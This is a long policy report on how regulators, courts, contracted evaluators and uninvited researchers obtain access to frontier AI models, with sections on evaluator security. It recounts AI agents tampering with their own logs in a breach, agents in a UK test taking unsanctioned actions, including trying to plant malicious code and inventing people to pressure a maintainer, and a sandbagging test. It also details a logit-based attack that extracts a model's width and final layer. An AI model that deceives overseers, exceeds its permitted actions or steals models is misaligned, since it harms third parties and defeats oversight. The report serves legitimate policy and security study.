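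The Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not define it. It specifies only that appropriate access may be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. A company that gives an evaluator API access for a week can currently argue that this is best practice, because few companies have offered more. The agreements signed this autumn may weaken that argument, since METR's terms at Anthropic show that deeper access is workable.

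The Code gives evaluators no rights of their own. If a company refuses an evaluator access, the evaluator can complain to the AI Office but cannot sue for access under the Code. A company that has not signed the Code can meet the Act's requirements in another way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, was the first US state law written for frontier models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a report on each new model and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general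 can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes the type of material removed and keeps the full version for five years. The company must disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it need not use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Goyal and colleagues list California, the EU and New York City among the places with recent laws that require audits or related assessments, and pressure for audits has grown since the summer. Under SB 53, however, the state still relies on what companies report about themselves.

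It also left the Hugging Face breach outside its reporting rules. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
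- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The last item is the closest fit, because some agents had tampered with their own logs. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and it is debatable whether that test was designed to bring out deception. For the duty to apply, OpenAI would also have had to accept that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the breach did not trigger the duty. The EU's rules define a serious incident more broadly, which would explain why OpenAI notified the EU of a breach that it had no duty to report to the state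 where it is based.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office currently relies on what developers disclose. The department's long experience of examining banks may matter if the legislature later gives the office inspection powers. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

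### What Washington can require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill in Congress, so it gives no one access. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal proposals would require frontier developers to undergo audits.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can already demand information and materials from companies without relying on an AI statute. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer written questions. It used this power in 2024 to study investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2025 to study chatbots that act as companions. When it suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, testimony and "tangible things". The company can ask the agency to drop the demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it.

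This makes the FTC's inquiry into the AI laboratories the strongest current federal means of obtaining internal records. It is untested whether "tangible things" would include a working copy of a model. The FTC also has a different purpose, which is to find deception and unfair practices. It would naturally target a company that misled the public about its safety testing, but a company that was open about a dangerous model might not have broken any rule the FTC enforces.

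The White House has relied on voluntary safety commitments, which companies made to the president in the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors will have no common standard to audit against until minimum standards for internal controls are issued, which is due by 31 January 2027. The auditors' access will presumably depend on their contracts, as it did for Apollo and METR.

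| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it can compel | Right to see a model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | In use since August | Documents and information | Only through records the company supplies |
| AI Act, Article 92 | In force, no use announced | Access to models, up to weights and source code | Yes, for the Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Nothing directly | No; signatories promise evaluators "appropriate" access |
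| California SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Nothing yet | No |
| FTC investigation | Inquiry open | Answers, documents, testimony | Internal records, yes; a model itself, untested |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing | No |

### Constitutional objections in the United States

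A US law modelled on Article 92 would face constitutional challenges, including one over property rights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. Monsanto had given a federal regulator test data on its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency use and disclose such data. The Court found a possible taking only for data that Monsanto had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. When the company submitted data under a law that explicitly allowed disclosure, it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and had accepted the terms in exchange for the right to sell its pesticides.

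A state's power to demand disclosure still has limits. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. The value of the ingredient lists depended on secrecy, and the companies got little in return for giving it up.

These cases suggest that who sees the information matters more than how deep the access goes. A law that let inspectors examine weights and activations in confidence would keep them secret, so a company would have a weak claim that the state had taken its property. It would be much easier to challenge a law that made companies publish their training methods. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by allowing redactions, though the public learns less as a result.

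The other main objection is compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have given more latitude to rules that make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. They are more suspicious of laws that make a company express a judgement. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against California twice on these grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that a law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech was probably unconstitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to making online services write assessments of how their products might expose children to harmful content.

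Both rulings worry supporters of AI safety laws, because a framework for catastrophic risk is also an assessment of how a product might cause harm. However, the earlier laws concerned opinions about lawful speech, whereas a developer's account of whether its model can help build a weapon is closer to a technical fact. But much of what overseers want to know is a matter of judgement, such as how likely a model is to be deceiving its testers, and a company could argue that the state has no right to make it take a public position.

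In the first case against an AI disclosure law, xAI raised both objections to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown that a high-level summary would reveal its trade secrets. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial court about a light requirement, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat a demand for the data itself.

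An order to open a model to inspectors would require less speech than an order to write a report, since the company need not say anything, but it would raise a Fourth Amendment question about searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police could not inspect hotels' guest records on demand unless the owner had a chance to contest the request before a neutral decision-maker. An AI inspection law could include a similar chance to object, as FTC demands already do, though this would slow inspectors after an incident.

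### Government testers without legal powers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), started in 2023 and also relies on voluntary access.

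The companies have sometimes given these institutes more access than ordinary customers get. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI had also given the British institute access to internal safeguard systems, including the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. Government testers also have advantages over nonprofits, such as classified knowledge of weapons and the clearance to handle it. A company may be more willing to show dangerous results to an agency that can keep them secret.

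The institutes have no recourse when a company refuses them access, as became clear in September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before the launch on 1 September, the first time it had excluded the institute from such tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had received the model. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly also without giving AISI access.

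In the later case, the US government seems to have been the obstacle. According to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from foreign partners until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, which de Zoete's letter confirms. AISI says it still works closely with both companies and with the US government.

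Before the EU's new powers took effect, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiation to test Anthropic's Mythos because the US government had tightly restricted the model's release abroad, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again. Article 92 might not help, because the Commission could order Anthropic to give it access to a model while the US government forbade it, and the company would have to disobey one of them. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by not selling the model in Europe, but the Commission would then have a much weaker claim to inspect it.

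## How do outsiders get access when a company refuses?

Most outsiders have neither an invitation from a developer nor the European Commission's powers. If they have grounds to sue the company, a judge can order it to produce evidence. That evidence has included material that even METR's access terms at Anthropic exclude, such as users' conversations. Those without grounds to sue can test the company's products without asking, though they mostly see what any customer sees.

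### What a judge can order

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. It covers documents, data and depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the effort of producing it must be in proportion to the case. If a company refuses, the other side can ask the judge to order it to comply, and a company that disobeys the order risks fines or losing the right to use certain evidence.

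Plaintiffs can get access without first proving their case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors accused Meta of training its Llama models on their books and asked for the datasets it had used for fine-tuning. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that they could not prove these datasets contained their books without access to them, and required them to show only that the search was worthwhile.

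Trade secrets are not exempt from discovery, but a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees them. Authors suing OpenAI in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York agreed on such terms with the company in the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025). Either side can mark material as confidential, for attorneys' eyes only, or as source code. Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may read the source code, on a computer with no network connection, and they may print at most 50 consecutive pages.

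Outsiders usually can't get a company's messages with its lawyers. Authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of books, and a magistrate judge ruled that the company had given up its right to keep its lawyers' messages about the deletion private. District Judge Sidney Stein reversed that ruling in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses Magistrate Judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney-client privilege* (2026).

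### Inside the inspection room

Training data is hard to hand over because there is so much of it. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, whereas its Facebook app has about 100 million lines of code, according to Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation*. The plaintiffs' experts therefore usually go to the data. OpenAI agreed to one of the first protocols for such inspections in September 2024, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, and other cases have borrowed from it. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that the experts had to go to OpenAI's San Francisco office, sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log, and work on a computer with no internet connection.

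Authors suing Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* agreed on a more detailed procedure in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025). They had to give five business days' notice of any inspection after the first, and name each reviewer at least three days before that person's first visit. Reviewers showed government photo ID, signed in and out, and worked from 9 to 5 at Anthropic's offices or another secure place it chose. They could not bring phones, cameras, laptops or drives.

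The computer came with a directory of the data, Python and four common packages for analysing data and text. The authors could ask for more software at their own expense, with five days' notice. Reviewers could take notes by hand or on a separate computer and list the files they found, but could not copy any of the data into their notes. Anthropic could watch from outside the room only to check for illicit copying, and its lawyers were not supposed to read the notes.

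To take evidence away, a reviewer saved the relevant passages in a folder called "Print Request", with their file names and line numbers. Anthropic then had five business days to deliver copies or object. If the two sides could not settle an objection, the authors could go to the judge.

The main weakness of these procedures is that the company owns the machine. Lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News spent more than 150 hours in November 2024 searching OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the search results on one of them. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, so the lawyers could no longer tell from the results where OpenAI had used the articles. The publishers had to redo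 a week's work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI replied that the publishers had asked for the change that caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*.

Experts also run short of computing power, as auditors do. In *Tremblay*, the plaintiffs abandoned a search for a single book in one dataset because it would have taken more than six hours. The law firm Sterne Kessler suggests that companies could instead give plaintiffs an index of hashes, short codes computed from each work, to compare with their own. Comparing hashes would be quick, but a small edit to a text normally changes its hash, and plaintiffs would have to trust that the index was complete.

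Judges have ruled differently on whether companies must produce very large datasets. In *Kadrey*, the court did not make Meta produce its raw data because it far exceeded the data Meta had actually used. But Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete dataset rather than just allow inspection, and told both sides to file an updated security protocol under seal.

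### Twenty million conversations

News publishers also wanted to know what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in their copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to erase (Wang (2025), *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The two sides later agreed to narrow this duty.

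In July the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which keeps tens of billions, offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI instead offered to search those conversations itself and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work. The publishers asked for all 20 million, and Wang agreed on 7 November.

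OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that the order exposed the private conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case, and that more than 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's outputs copied articles. The publishers called the privacy concern a pretext.

Judge Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. He was satisfied with three safeguards: the cut from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI had cited an earlier case in which an appeals court gave strong protection to secretly recorded phone calls. Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had typed their messages voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He also held that a judge need not choose the least intrusive method of discovery, and that conversations that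 copied none of the articles were still relevant because they might help OpenAI argue fair use.

The ruling matters beyond copyright because it rejects having the company do the searching, which is the arrangement the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to start from. Stein's reasoning on privacy is weaker. Users who chose to confide in a chatbot didn't agree to share those conversations with a newspaper's lawyers, and removing names doesn't anonymise a conversation in which someone describes their own job, town and illness.

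In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations and parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal. She also found that the witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The new logs predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They could therefore help show how much of the later reduction in copied text came from the filter.

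In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data for their articles. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the publishers say an employee's deposition contradicts the company's earlier claims. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its tools or breaking the preservation order. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that the sanctions could bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence.

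In October, while opposing the news publishers' motion for summary judgment, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the sample (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). That is about one in 830,000 conversations, so a sample of 100,000 would most likely have contained none. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 cases. In early November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win part of the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

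### Has a court ordered access to weights?

No court is known to have ordered a frontier developer to hand over its weights or activations. The closest order applies to Disney and other film studios, which are suing the AI image company Midjourney. Midjourney asked to see the studios' own AI work. According to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the studios must produce documents showing how they developed any consumer image or video generators featuring the works in dispute, including "training datasets, datasources, or model weights". Documents about weights may fall well short of a working copy of a model.

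Copyright plaintiffs often don't need a model's weights, because they can look for copying in the training data and the outputs. A case about what a model would do in other circumstances might require access to the model itself, an issue that California's new suit over OpenAI's loss of control could raise. A judge would then have to decide whether to let experts run a frontier model in a locked room, which takes far more hardware than reading files.

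### Testing without permission

Researchers who don't sue can buy an ordinary account, but the terms of service typically forbid bypassing safety measures. If researchers break those terms, the company can close the account without going to court or sue for breach of contract. In 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, because the newspaper had used repeated prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles.

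Researchers who test a model without the company's permission may face claims under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue over losses of at least $5,000. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to see. This probably protects a researcher who uses a normal account to ask a chatbot questions the company forbids, but the Court left open whether a written rule alone can put something off limits. A researcher who returns after a ban is in a worse position, since in 2016 an appeals court ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after being told to stop.

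Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue. The policy covers research on security flaws, so a study of whether a model flatters or deceives its users might not qualify.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act poses a further risk. It generally bans circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024). The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one to study the trustworthiness of AI, including biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs.

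The Copyright Office recommended against a proposed DMCA exemption for AI security research, and the exemption failed. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office reasoned that an exemption would not remove the obstacles researchers described, because these came mostly from terms of service and safety guidelines rather than technical locks. The Office took no position on the value of the research and suggested that Congress or another agency might act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had given different advice, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

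The refusal to grant researchers an exemption from section 1201 is less damaging than it sounds, because it implies that section 1201 is not their main obstacle. But it does not protect them if a court later treats a safety filter or an account ban as a technical lock.

### A promise not to sue

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for reporting security flaws. It also proposes a technical safe harbour, in which they promise not to close the researchers' accounts. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for ordinary security flaws.

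The most important detail is how to decide who counts as acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement for themselves at the time, and the proposal would end their sole discretion. Companies have a reason to want control, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends much the same prompts as someone who wants to make one. But a researcher can't rely on a company's promise if the company can decide after an embarrassing result that the work was not in good faith.

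The main commitment companies have made since then is the promise in the EU's Code of Practice not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. This is close to the legal safe harbour, but it covers evaluators the company has given access to, so it does little for researchers who were turned down or never asked.

### What each route can find

In a lawsuit, experts can search training data that uninvited researchers won't see, and lawyers can question employees under oath. Apollo, by contrast, can't rely on an OpenAI employee's word alone. Discovery also reaches messages not meant for outsiders. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that, in filings unsealed in September, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT wrote that the company's products are "largely substitutive, period" for publishers' work.

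A judge also makes the final decision on what becomes public. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. Victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI, which had asked to keep the logs sealed. Head Topics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case* reports that the judge allowed only narrow redactions, covering advice on weapons and tactics.

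Discovery is limited to the claims in the case. An expert looking for newspaper articles has no reason to check the same data for dangerous biology, and the protective order stops the expert from passing anything confidential to a safety researcher. A researcher who only fears that a model is deceptive has no claim to bring, and so can't use discovery at all. Discovery is also slow. The Times sued in December 2023, and Judge Stein resolved the dispute over the 20 million conversations more than two years later. By then OpenAI had replaced the models that produced many of them.

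An uninvited tester can choose any question, start the same day and publish without asking the company. But unless the model is open-weight, like Kimi K3, the tester sees only its outputs, so the test has the same blind spots as any black-box audit.

Tests run without a company's cooperation can also help start a lawsuit. The Times prompted ChatGPT to reproduce its articles and attached examples to its complaint, long before its experts saw any training data. A researcher who found a product behaving dangerously could give an injured user or a state attorney general grounds to seek the company's records on it.

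## What can leak through an evaluator's access?

Developers often restrict outsiders' access on security grounds. A company that gives an evaluator access has to rely on that evaluator's laptops, passwords and staff as well as its own. How much an attacker could gain depends on what the evaluator can access. A thief who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards, while one who steals an ordinary customer key can only run up a bill until someone cancels the key.

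*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts developers' security at about level 3 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not a determined government. A nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen employees is unlikely to do better, and a government that wanted a model's secrets could attack whichever organisation was weaker.

### Which access carries which risk

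The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to map these risks. It drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories:

- model theft, by copying the weights or by distillation (training a new model on the original's answers);
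- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety controls;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- credential compromise, meaning stolen passwords or keys;
- access persistence, meaning access that stays open after the work ends.

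They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other dangers. They rate how much each type of access contributes to each danger. Their summary mentions six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows. If a row below omits a danger, they considered it not applicable.

| Access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies, including logits | Jailbreaks | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
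| Reading internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation, credentials | |
| Changing internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | |
| Settings, such as system prompts | | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Jailbreaks |
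| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and outside connections | Persistence | Jailbreaks | |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The ratings don't measure damage, so leaked test results and stolen weights can both be rated "high" even though losing the weights would be far worse. They also don't estimate how often such attacks happen. They are based on published research, known incidents and the taskforce's judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

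They consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access overall. Evaluators may need it, however, since fine-tuning finally restored the hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer then deletes, the changes can't affect anyone else's use of the model. Much of the danger therefore depends on what happens to the altered copy.

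The proposed controls mostly come from ordinary computer security. For weights, Hurel and colleagues suggest secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read, and environments that block copying. Evaluators would pass a security assessment before getting access, log in with hardware keys, and lose their credentials automatically when the work ends. Developers would handle the technical controls, and developers and evaluators would share responsibility for most of the procedures and contract terms. Hurel and colleagues list no control for model manipulation, although they include isolated fine-tuning as a control on jailbreaks.

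Some of these controls would also hamper oversight. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, but the European Commission can make developers switch off this kind of logging to protect its own test questions.

### How logits reveal a model's size

Some information leaks even if nobody breaks a rule, because an evaluator can calculate it from the model's answers. The best-understood case involves logits.

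A model's last step is to turn a hidden vector, g, into one logit per token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, W:

z = W g

The hidden vector has h numbers, where h is the model's width, and W has one row per token and h columns. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden vector of (1, 2) gives logits of (1, 2, 3), and (2, 1) gives (2, 1, 3). The third logit always equals the sum of the first two. A later reply of (4, 5, 9) adds nothing new because it is twice the first reply plus the second. Someone who saw only the replies could work out that the model's width was two.

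Now take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,000. The outsider sends n different prompts and puts the replies side by side as the columns of a table, Q, with 50,000 rows. If H is the table of the n hidden vectors, then

Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ 2,000

The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Every column of Q is a mixture of the same 2,000 columns of W, so the rank can't exceed 2,000 however many prompts the outsider sends. After 1,000 prompts, the rank is normally 1,000, which shows only that the width is at least that large. After 2,500 prompts, the rank is only 2,000, which is the width. The method assumes that the columns of W are independent and that the hidden vectors vary in all 2,000 directions, which is nearly always true in practice.

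Rounding errors make every column of Q look slightly independent, so the outsider calculates Q's singular values, which measure how much the replies vary in each independent direction. The first 2,000 are large and the rest are close to zero, so the largest proportional drop marks the width.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested whether a model's width can be recovered from its output logits, using open models whose width they could check. They collected the logits from many queries into a matrix and looked for a sharp drop in its singular values, which marks the width. For a Pythia model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, it came at 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

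The same calculation recovers W itself, apart from an unknown 2,000 by 2,000 transformation. In the example, W holds 100 million weights.

### What it cost to do this to OpenAI's models

Commercial services didn't return full logits in early 2024. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens at a time a bonus large enough to put them in the top five with the token that was normally most likely. They then took the difference between each token's log probability and that of the normally top token, and subtracted the bonus to get the difference between their original logits.

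An attacker who wants only the model's width needs logits for slightly more tokens than the width and can ignore the rest of the vocabulary. For the example model, collecting logits for 2,500 tokens on each of 2,500 prompts would take about 1.6 million queries at four logits per query.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers spent $1 to find that its ada model had a width of 1,024 and $2 to find that its babbage model had a width of 2,048. Extracting the whole final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting those models' final layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

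OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing queries that combine the bonus with a request for log probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider can also add noise to the logits or pad the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes using a text-watermarking method to make small changes to the logits that would spoil the estimate of the rank without making the model less useful.

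An evaluator with full logits could work out a model's width with about 2,500 queries, whereas a customer in 2024 needed 1.6 million. The evaluator could do this even under a contract that withholds architecture details, as METR's terms at Anthropic do.

This leak is probably small, however. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the final layer and no obvious way to extract the layers before it, which involve more than a single multiplication. Adding noise to the logits would also make them less precise, and so less useful to an evaluator. If the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement, it would be simpler for the developer to disclose the width and cover it in the contract.

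### METR's stolen key and exposed database

The two documented security incidents at an evaluator in 2026, both described in an August post by METR (2026), involved much more ordinary failures. METR sorts its data into four levels: published material; unpublished results and keys for public models; transcripts and keys for private models, hidden reasoning or models without safeguards; and highly sensitive information such as training methods and release dates.

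In March, a METR researcher with no access to the top two levels was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had put the server on the public internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently turned the login off and left the server open for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker scanned lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker spent about $600,000 of free credit, which the developer had given METR, on public models.

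METR missed the theft partly because its own tests use so many tokens and produce so many spurious errors. Its dashboard also left out requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so it received no bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. When METR noticed the theft, it cancelled the researcher's access, replaced the keys on the server and told the developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found that the attacker had got nothing beyond the one key.

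In early May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through the public website where it displays transcripts. The queries were supposed to reach only published data, but a bug also gave access to unpublished results. The database also held some data from private models, which METR had included by mistake.

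An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR then took the service offline and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same service in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug, and thinks it highly unlikely that they could have found and downloaded the sensitive transcripts without triggering an error message. METR had already taken the service down once, after the warning, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

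As far as METR can tell, neither incident gave outsiders access to hidden reasoning, private models, models without safeguards, or developers' confidential information. METR calls both near misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of keys.

In RUSI's terms, the first incident was a credential compromise through query access, which Hurel and colleagues rate medium, and the second was an accidental exposure of evaluation data, which they rate high. The second is more worrying for developers because METR's barriers around sensitive data didn't protect transcripts that someone had put in the wrong place.

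### When a test harms someone else

Tests can also harm people unconnected to the developer or the evaluator. The RUSI taskforce's matrix concentrated on human attackers and mistakes and largely set aside models that misbehave on their own. Two months after RUSI published it, models being tested at outside organisations were attacking real targets.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and the filters that block hacking turned off. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

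In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused. Other agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm, but said it was sometimes narrowly avoided. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

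AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It had also set up some runs so that the agent wrongly believed the task was impossible within the rules.

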